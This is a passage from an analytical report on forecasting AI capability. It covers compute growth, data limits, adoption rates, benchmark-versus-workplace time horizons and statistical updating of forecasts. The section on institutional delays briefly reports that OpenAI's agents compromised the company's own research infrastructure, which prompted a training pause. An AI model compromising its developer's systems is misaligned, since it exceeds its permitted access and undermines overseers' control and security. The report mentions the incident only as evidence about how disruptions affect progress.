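More recent spending has grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. These figures measure spending over a period, whereas the $15 billion and the trillion are values of a stock. If a company buys the same number of chips every year, its spending stays flat while its stock grows. Higher rental prices also raise spending without adding compute, and the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. The growth rates are still roughly comparable, since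 Edelman and Ho took their 2.2 from OpenAI's spending, which rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later.

Faster spending means their starting rate was too low, but it is weak evidence about lead times. After one year, the calculation gives a stock of $33 billion without the delays and $30 billion with them, a gap too small to detect. After three years, the figures are $160 billion and $84 billion, so the argument should become testable around 2028.

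The weakest part of the argument is the claim that investors wait for returns. If companies start the next site before the last one has earned anything, a longer lead time delays the schedule instead of lengthening every step, and the date is nearer 2032 than 2035. There is some evidence that companies do this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI companies are planning projects that cost far more than their profits, and it concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Construction can also finish sooner than expected. Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to be the world's largest site by early 2028.

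### Inference capacity and a possible shortage

Training and serving paying customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran the same model. The estimate used Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and the latest generation of Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With short inputs, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per second, but with the long inputs typical of extended coding sessions, they could produce only 500 million.

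This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand grow about tenfold. Epoch estimates current demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so there may already be a shortage for long requests but not for short ones. But the demand figures combine large and small models, and efficiency is improving fast enough that small models can do work that used to need large ones. Higher chip prices and Anthropic's limits on usage at busy times still suggest that supply is tight.

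Later data suggest a better outlook for supply. Epoch AI found in November that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the index behind the new estimate, which also counts memory and communication between chips. Agents need a lot of both, and a measure of peak computing power doesn't include them.

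The two growth rates also show why one trend line may not fit all chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips differ in their balance of computing power and memory, so two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in how well they train models or serve users. As designs diverge, a forecaster needs separate projections for training and inference.

A compute shortage could speed up or slow down capability progress. It raises AI companies' revenue, which pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But a shortage also makes research more expensive, because the company could have used the same chips to serve customers. The higher research cost comes before the extra chips, since new sites take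 about two years to build.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn a compute projection into a forecast of METR's time horizon. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when companies run more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

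The first equation implies that

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The second makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, R, the result is

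growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant too, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Their estimates of about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β imply that the horizon's growth rate is roughly 0.9 times that of compute. Fourfold yearly growth in compute then implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's measurement for that period, and twofold growth implies about fourteen months.

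The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, which excludes a feedback loop from AI to software progress. Researchers don't appear in the second equation, so AI systems that did their work could not speed up the research. Whitfill and colleagues say the model would stop applying if such a loop took off. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers,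 whose number and skill grow with the horizon, could change the result completely.

The historical data can't test this assumption because compute and the horizon both grew exponentially. A model in which time alone drives progress would fit about as well, just as Moore's law and Wright's law fit the same cost data. Whitfill and colleagues have independent evidence for the link between training compute and the horizon. They compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which share the same algorithms within each family, and found that a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the models used their compute. The gains levelled off slightly at the top. If that continues, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

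The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for ECI. It assumes that the recent gain of 14 points a year came from fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency, and that ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 14 / log₁₀(15), or 11.9 points. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows 7.5-fold and ECI gains 10.4 points a year. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions.

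| Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year | Five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5× | Any steady rate | 14 | 70 |
| Slows to 2.5× | Stays at 10× | 11.5 | 58 |
| Slows to 2.5× | Stays at 3× | 10.4 | 52 |
| Slows to 2.5× | Slows in proportion | 8.0 | 40 |

The dispute over whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold changes the five-year forecast by only 6 points, because a higher estimate means that effective compute grows faster but each tenfold increase adds fewer points. Whether efficiency depends on compute changes the forecast by 12 to 18 points. Even the lowest forecast is well inside the range of 22 to 108 points that the short ECI record allows, and it rests on the pessimistic assumption that the slowdown begins immediately.

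### When total compute is right but its allocation is wrong

These calculations assume that the training compute of the best models grew fivefold a year, and GPT-5 is a counterexample. Its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training alone to stay on the old trend. Yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

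OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in new methods of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. These methods had led to reasoning models. Epoch illustrates the benefit with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something.

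In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have meant about 56 times as much. The models trained with the most compute did follow the fivefold trend, but they often weren't the best. Over the same period, the highest ECI score rose from 126 to 150.

A forecaster could therefore have predicted OpenAI's total compute correctly and still have been badly wrong about GPT-5's training run. Separately forecasting and checking total compute, the share for research and the size of the largest final run helps catch this kind of error. If total compute falls short of the forecast, the assumptions about money or lead times need revising. If the total is right but training runs are smaller than expected while scores stay on trend, the forecaster can keep the supply forecast but has to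 revise the assumed link between training compute and capability.

Whitfill and colleagues' model accounts for GPT-5 better than a projection of training runs does, because its input is all research compute, which kept growing. If the forecaster supplied only a company's total compute, the model would miss a shift of chips from research to customers. Total compute would then match the forecast while research compute fell below it, and scores would start to fall behind the trend some months later. Outsiders may not see the shift in the compute data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives only a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, because it isn't clear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

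## Projecting data, institutions and adoption

Training data, institutions and adoption also affect what AI can do and when it starts to matter, but they are harder to project than compute and rarely follow smooth curves. Forecasters can still estimate how likely each is to cause a delay and how long it would last.

### When human text runs out

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and newer models have generally used more of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when a single training run would use all public text. The first version projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

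The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times still helps, which multiplies the stock by three to five. The two corrections roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

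The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they reach the effective stock after

ln(400/10) / ln(2.4) = 4.2 years,

or in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues average this projection with another, in which the amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. The two give similar results until about 2030.

Because demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the projected exhaustion date only slightly. The top of the range for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but demand growing 2.4-fold a year would cover that difference in about three years. For the same reason, finding more text would not delay exhaustion by much. Private messages and closed platforms would raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would add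 only a year and a half. Privacy law and poor quality would probably make much of that text unusable.

### What happened instead

Demand for text has probably grown more slowly than projected. Training compute for most leading models grew less than threefold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, so by the square-root rule they needed at most 1.7 times as much text. The projected growth of 2.4-fold a year would have meant nine times as much. Companies may have used more text than the rule implies, because a smaller model trained on extra text costs less to run.

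OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could easily have concluded that data had become a limit. Perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

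In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, a shortage of text didn't cause the plateau. The evidence comes from one company and a small sample of test text, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

Companies also found other sources of training data, including synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Repeated training on such text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, but synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Computers can also check the answers in reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets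 of tasks for a model to practise on.

The main constraint has therefore shifted from the amount of text towards the supply of tasks that a computer can grade. That supply is much larger for programming than for managing people. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so a data shortage could slow progress on workplace skills that are hard to grade well before it shows up in ECI.

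### Entering a limit as a probability and a delay

A possible data limit should enter the forecast as a probability and a delay, rather than as a date when progress stops. Villalobos and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2023 gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 10% and assumes that a stall would stop all progress for 18 months while companies looked for substitutes. At 14 ECI points a year, the stall would remove 21 points, so the five-year gain is 70 points with 90% probability and 49 points with 10%. The average falls by only about 2 points and the median stays the same, but the low end of the range falls considerably. Assuming that progress stops in mid-2028 would cut the forecast gain to little more than 20 points.

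The forecaster should revise the 10% as evidence arrives. OpenAI's pre-training gains in 2026 are a reason to lower it, while a run of much larger models with little improvement in perplexity would be a reason to raise it.

Data and compute limits also partly offset each other. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from 2024, models would use up the effective stock of text in about 4.6 years under the square-root rule. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take eight. A forecaster who has already allowed for slower compute growth shouldn't also subtract the full penalty for running out of text.

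### Institutional delays

Some institutions slow the development of AI, while others slow its use. A forecast of benchmark scores has to account only for the first kind, but a forecast of economic effects has to account for both.

| Source of delay | What it slows | Can a forecaster date it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses and shelved releases | Development | No |
| Agreed limits on frontier models | Development | Not before there is an agreement |
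| Grid approvals | Development | Yes, site by site |
| Laws with start dates | Either | Yes, but the dates can move |
| Procurement and retraining | Use | Roughly, from how long they usually take |
| Accidents and court rulings on liability | Use | No |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of how much a shock disrupts AI development. In July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. But the chips assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so the restriction had little effect on OpenAI's total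 compute use.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Two two-week pauses a year would reduce annual progress by about one ECI point if all progress stopped during them. The reduction would probably be smaller if researchers moved the chips to other useful work.

A coordinated slowdown would reduce gains much more, because companies couldn't switch to another frontier model. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later proposed common limits on perplexity and other measures, which companies would not cross until they were better at monitoring AI behaviour. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz treats collective action as a separate possibility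 that would lengthen his forecasts. A forecaster can do the same with numbers. For example, a one-year halt would lower the five-year gain by 14 points, so a 20% chance of one lowers the average gain by about 3 points.

Legal dates are easier to include in a forecast. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU originally set its duties for high-risk uses of AI to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, then postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so even a date set in law needs some allowance for delay.

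### How quickly firms adopt AI

Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau now asks about use in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. The share that said yes to this broader question rose from 18% to 22% over about eight months to the summer of 2026.

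Joining the two series would greatly exaggerate the growth. Adoption often follows an S-curve, along which the odds of using a technology (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. The odds grew about 1.7-fold a year on the old question and 1.5-fold on the new one, but the joined series would show them doubling every year. At the new question's rate, half of firms will use AI by about the end of 2029, while the joined series would put that in 2028. Under both questions, a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

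Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions limit how quickly organisations reorganise around AI. Developing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and faster progress in the first does little to speed up the last. Electric motors brought factories large productivity gains only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Safety requirements slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a surprisingly good model should barely change a forecast of economic effects.

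Scott Alexander, who has worked with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. AI companies can also adopt their own models quickly. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By October, they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

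Running time doesn't measure useful output, and few employers have a staff of AI experts. But if AI speeds up AI research, it could have large effects before most firms have changed how they work. How quickly institutions change is therefore more useful for forecasting employment than for forecasting the next model's capabilities.

### Benchmark tasks and workplace tasks

Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. One of his critics points instead to the exponential growth of METR's time horizon and ECI. Hanania answers with a chart by Ramez Naam that compares benchmark results with work inside AI companies.

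Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the task lengths that ECI scores imply on METR's scale with the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies. Those tasks take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail, so Naam corrects the success rate for both. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones has a raw success rate of 72%. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives October success rates of 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. On a rough logistic curve through those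 two figures, lowering the threshold from 80% to 72% doubles the task length, which is far too little to account for a 33-fold gap.

Different ways of timing people could explain more of the gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume expert speed, a tenfold correction would reduce its gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Measurement error explains much less, since METR (2026) puts its usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, though the error is larger for recent models.

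Naam's other claim, that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark ones, depends heavily on the 80% threshold. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Rough curves through the March and October figures give these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
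| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50%, growth is close to the benchmark trend, while at 80% it is far slower. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures are especially uncertain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the data. If the pattern is real, agents are improving quickly on long tasks but still fail too many short ones.

The threshold that matters depends on how hard it is to find and fix mistakes. A researcher can discard a bad experiment, but a hospital can't treat patients with a system that fails half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises the 50% horizon because such a low threshold has little to do with reliability.

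OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that part of the improvement could also come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The data overstate progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they assigned harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI also revised its method between the September and November reports, so forecasters should check how the definitions changed before combining the two series.

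No single horizon applies to all workplace tasks. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for its mostly software tasks, so gaps as large as Naam's can occur even between sets of test tasks.

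Real work is also harder to define and grade. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, have changing goals and leave room for disagreement about whether the result is good. METR's original study rated its tasks for this kind of messiness, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

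### One capability forecast, three dates

Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to keep doubling every four months and wants to know when AI will complete 40-hour tasks with 80% success. If the forecaster starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI in October 2026, the answer depends on where those tasks come from.

| Target | Change needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result | From 9 hours to 40 hours, or 2.2 doublings | Mid-2027 |
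| Real work inside an AI company | From 16 minutes to 40 hours, or 7.2 doublings | Early 2029 |
| 10% lower employment in one occupation | Adoption by half of firms, 5.5–8 years later | 2034–37 |

The employment estimate assumes that firms which adopt the technology need 20% fewer people in that occupation, so employment is 10% lower once half have adopted it. It also assumes that 5% of firms adopt it immediately and that the odds of adoption then grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, as in the Census data. The effect could come earlier, because firms will start using AI for shorter tasks before 2029. It could also be smaller or not occur at all, because cheaper work may increase demand. If the workplace horizon doubles only every 19 months, the second date moves to about 2038, and the third is delayed too.

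If Claude Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the trend is real and lasting, it brings all three dates forward by about five months. That is more than half the wait for the benchmark result but only about 5% of the wait for the employment effect. Doubling the speed of adoption would bring the employment effect forward by three or four years and leave the benchmark date unchanged.

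## Calculating how far one release should move a forecast

When a company releases a model, nobody knows how much of the model's lead over the trend will last. But a forecaster who knows the usual measurement error and how far real capability tends to differ from its trend can calculate how much of the lead to count.

The worked examples below use invented numbers. Unless otherwise stated, ECI rises by 15 points a year, a leading model comes out every three months, and the measurement error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. That error is realistic, since Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies about the same.

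### The weight on a new score

Suppose that real capability rises along the trend but also drifts away from it in small random steps, and that the effect of each step lasts. A published score equals real capability plus a measurement error unrelated to the error in the next score. The residual therefore contains some drift, which the forecaster should keep, and some error, which the forecaster should ignore. The best compromise is to move the estimate by a fixed fraction of the residual:

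new estimate = predicted score + K × residual

Engineers call K the gain. It has nothing to do with the volatility K in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

To find K, let R be the variance of the measurement error, and let P be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about real capability just before a release. K is the share of the residual's variance that comes from uncertainty about capability:

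K = P / (P + R)

The new score reduces the uncertainty from P to KR. Capability then drifts until the next release, which adds qR, where q is the signal-to-noise ratio. After enough releases, the reduction and the increase balance, and P returns to the same value each time:

P = KR + qR

Substituting this into the equation for K cancels R and leaves K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

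If the drift between releases has a standard deviation of 1 point, q is 1²/2², or 0.25, and K is 0.39. A release 4 points above its predicted score then raises the estimate by 1.6 points. The table gives the result for other values of q.

| q | K | Effect of a 4-point residual | Releases until a score's weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.7 points | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.1 points | 7 |
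| 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.6 points | 5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.5 points | 2 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 3.3 points | 1 |

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (2017) describes this model as a compromise between two extremes. If q is close to zero, nearly all the surprises are noise, and the forecaster should average a long run of past residuals. If q is very large, the forecaster should rely almost entirely on the latest score. When q is small, K is close to the square root of q, so a forecaster who overestimates q fourfold gives a release nearly twice the weight it should have.

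The result comes from economics. In the 1950s Milton Friedman assumed, with only an informal justification, that people forecast their income from an average of past incomes in which each older year counts for less. John Muth showed in 1960 that this is the best rule if income is a random walk plus temporary noise, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains. The latest observation gets weight K, the one before gets K(1 − K), and so on. *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives an equivalent formula for K, as well as the measure of memory in the table's last column.

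Muth's rule gives the same forecast for every future date. With a fixed trend added, the release that raises next quarter's forecast by 1.6 points also raises the five-year forecast by 1.6 points.

K stays constant only if releases come at regular intervals and Epoch measures them all equally well. Otherwise, the forecaster can calculate the weight as P / (P + R), using the error of the particular score. With q at 0.25, P is about 2.6. If a model has few benchmark results and an error of 5 points instead of 2, R rises from 4 to 25 and the weight falls from 0.39 to 0.09. The same 4-point residual then moves the estimate by 0.4 points.

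### When the slope can drift too

Nobody is sure of the slope, so a more realistic model lets it drift as well. *The local linear trend model* sets out the equations:

score = level + measurement error

next level = level + slope + level drift

next slope = slope + slope drift

The forecaster now has to divide each residual between a correction to the level and a correction to the slope. Programs that track moving objects must likewise estimate both position and velocity from noisy readings of position. *State Estimation* (2026) gives a simple method with two constant gains, α and β. The level changes by α times the residual and the slope by β/T times the residual, where T is the time between observations.

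The balancing argument that gave K also gives α and β. Let s be the variance of the slope's drift between releases, in points per release interval, divided by R. Then

α² = q(1 − α) + β(2 − α)

β² = s(1 − α)

If the slope never drifts, s and β are zero and the first equation gives K again. Suppose instead that the rate of progress, measured in points per year, typically drifts by 1 over a year and by 0.5 between quarterly releases. This makes s about 0.004. With q still at 0.25, α is 0.46 and β is 0.046.

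A release 4 points above its predicted score now raises the level by 1.8 points and the rate by 0.7 points a year. The one-year forecast rises by 2.6 points and the five-year forecast by 5.5. Two-thirds of the five-year change comes from the increase in the rate.

That correction is small because one score contains much less information about slope than about level. In this example, a release reduces the standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate by 26% for the level but only 5% for the slope. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a slope calculated from two releases three months apart has a standard error of 11 points a year, nearly as much as the trend itself. Nine quarterly releases over two years would reduce that error to about 1 point a year if measurement error were the only reason scores deviated from the trend line.

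A forecaster may be tempted to use a larger β in order to notice an acceleration sooner. *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (2008) gives a formula for the cost. Measurement error makes the estimated slope fluctuate with a standard deviation of

(β/T) × √(2R / (α(4 − 2α − β)))

In the example, the fluctuation is 0.44 points a year, and doubling β roughly doubles it. More frequent releases also increase it, because T is in the denominator. If companies released models monthly and the forecaster kept the old gains, the fluctuation would triple to 1.3 points a year, or more than 6 points in a five-year forecast.

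### Three explanations for a large surprise

A constant gain treats every residual as the same mixture of drift and error, which is reasonable when residuals are small. A very large residual is more likely to come from something unusual, such as a badly measured score or a real jump.

If unusually large measurement errors are common, a big residual deserves less than the normal weight. Harvey and Luati (2012), in *Filtering with heavy tails*, replace the residual v with

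u = v / (1 + v²/(ν × scale²))

before multiplying by the gain. The scale is the usual size of prediction errors, and a low ν means that extreme errors are common. If ν is 6 and the scale is 2 points, a residual of 4 counts as 2.4, but a residual of 8 counts as only 2.2. Beyond a certain size, a bigger surprise moves the forecast less. When Harvey and Luati fitted their model to US economic growth, it reacted less than the standard filter to the sharp fall at the start of 2009.

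Discounting a large residual is a mistake if the jump is real. *On detecting and estimating a major level or slope change* (1989) points out that exponential smoothing, which is equivalent to using a constant gain, adapts poorly to major changes in level or slope. To handle such changes, the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had already proposed describing each type of event explicitly and updating its probability with every new observation.

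Suppose a release scores 4 points above the old trend, three months after the last release. The forecaster considers three explanations and gives each a prior probability, which is its probability before the score is known. All the numbers are again invented.

- Nothing has changed (70%), so the expected residual is zero.
- There has been a level shift of 3.75 points (20%).
- The rate of progress has doubled since the last release (10%). An extra 15 points a year for a quarter of a year also gives 3.75 points.

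With normally distributed errors, the likelihood of the score under each explanation is proportional to

exp(−½ × ((actual residual − expected residual) / 2)²)

If nothing has changed, the score is 4 points, or two standard deviations, from the predicted value, and the likelihood is exp(−2), or 0.135. For each of the other two explanations, the score is 0.25 points from the predicted value, and the likelihood is 0.992. The forecaster multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each result by the sum of these products, 0.392, to get the updated probabilities.

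| Explanation | Prior | Expected residual | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 0 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 24% |
| Level shift | 20% | 3.75 | 0.992 | 0.198 | 51% |
| Doubled rate | 10% | 3.75 | 0.992 | 0.099 | 25% |

The release makes it likely that something has changed, but it can't show whether the change was a level shift or a doubled rate, because both explanations predicted the same score. The level shift was twice as probable as the doubled rate before the release, and it still is.

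If the doubled rate lasted five years, ECI would end up 79 points above the old trend, compared with 3.75 for the level shift. The average forecast, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 22 points above the old trend, up from about 9 before the release. The median explanation is still the level shift, at 3.75 points. Neither the average nor the median is a good summary on its own, so a forecaster in this position should publish the probabilities.

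Six months later another model comes out and scores 10 points above the old trend. Nine months have now passed since the possible change, so the expected gap is 15 × 0.75, or 11.25 points, if the rate doubled, and still 3.75 points if there was only a level shift. The updated probabilities from the first release become the priors for the second.

| Explanation | Prior | Expected residual | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
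|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24% | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 | under 0.1% |
| Level shift | 51% | 3.75 | 0.0076 | 0.0038 | 2% |
| Doubled rate | 25% | 11.25 | 0.823 | 0.208 | 98% |

The second score is about 109 times as likely under a doubled rate as under a level shift. Even a much more sceptical forecaster, who initially gave the doubled rate 1% and no change 79%, would now give the doubled rate 84%.

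### How far to trust the 98%

The calculation assumes that the two scores have independent errors, but they may share some, for instance if both companies have begun training models to do well on the same benchmarks. The forecaster may also have the old rate wrong. The table shows the probabilities recalculated with some of these errors added to the independent error of 2 points.

| Extra error | No change | Level shift | Doubled rate |
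|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 points, common to both scores | 1% | 9% | 89% |
| 4 points, common to both scores | 16% | 13% | 71% |
| Old rate uncertain by 3 points a year | 1% | 19% | 80% |

An error shared by both scores weakens the result because it can raise them together, which makes two high readings less surprising when nothing has changed. It also increases the total error. Correlation alone would not have weakened the case against a level shift. If each score's total error stayed at 2 points and half its variance were shared, the probability of the doubled rate would rise to over 99%. The shared error cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from the other, and a single level shift can't explain the 6-point rise between them.

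An error in the old rate is harder to deal with because its effect grows with time, as the effect of a doubled rate does. Comparing more releases with the same faulty trend line won't fix it.

The 98% probability that the rate doubled holds only if one of the three explanations is true, and the list may also be incomplete. For example, it leaves out a second level shift. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a 3.75-point jump between the first and second releases, whatever happened before the first. Two jumps would put the model 7.5 points above the old trend, reasonably close to the observed 10, and the probability of a doubled rate would fall to 77%. A rate that rose by half, or doubled for six months and then fell back, would also take some of the probability.

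### Weighting two forecasts by horizon

The only forecast so far extends the recent trend. Most forecasters also have a structural forecast, built from inputs such as compute, and need to decide how much weight to give each. The trend forecast is usually more accurate at short horizons, but its errors grow faster with time than those of the structural forecast.

If the two forecasts are unbiased and have independent errors with variances A and B, a combination that gives weight w to the first has an error variance of

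w²A + (1 − w)²B

This is smallest when

w = B / (A + B)

Each forecast's weight is then inversely proportional to its error variance. Bates and Granger introduced this method in 1969 (reviewed in Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, *Forecast combinations*, 2022). The variances are for errors at a particular horizon, so the weights can differ between one-year and five-year forecasts.

Suppose the recent trend is typically off by 4 points at one year and 30 at five, and the structural forecast by 8 and 20. At one year, the weight on the recent trend is 64 / (16 + 64), or 0.8. At five years, it is 400 / (900 + 400), or about 0.31.

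| Horizon | Error of recent trend | Error of structural forecast | Weight on recent trend | Error of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 points | 8 points | 80% | 3.6 points |
| 5 years | 30 points | 20 points | 31% | 16.6 points |

If the recent trend implies a gain of 15 points a year and the structural forecast is 10 points a year, the combined forecast is a gain of 14 points after one year and 58 after five. If both errors grow linearly between those dates, the two forecasts should get equal weight at a little over two years.

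The weights also determine how far a single release moves the combined forecast. In the example with a drifting slope, a 4-point residual raised the trend forecast by 2.6 points at one year and 5.5 at five. If the structural forecast stays the same, the combined forecast rises by 2.0 points at one year and 1.7 at five. If the structural forecast also starts from the revised level, the combined forecast rises by 2.4 and 3.0 points. In both cases, the combined five-year forecast moves by less than a fifth of its typical error.

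### Errors that both forecasts share

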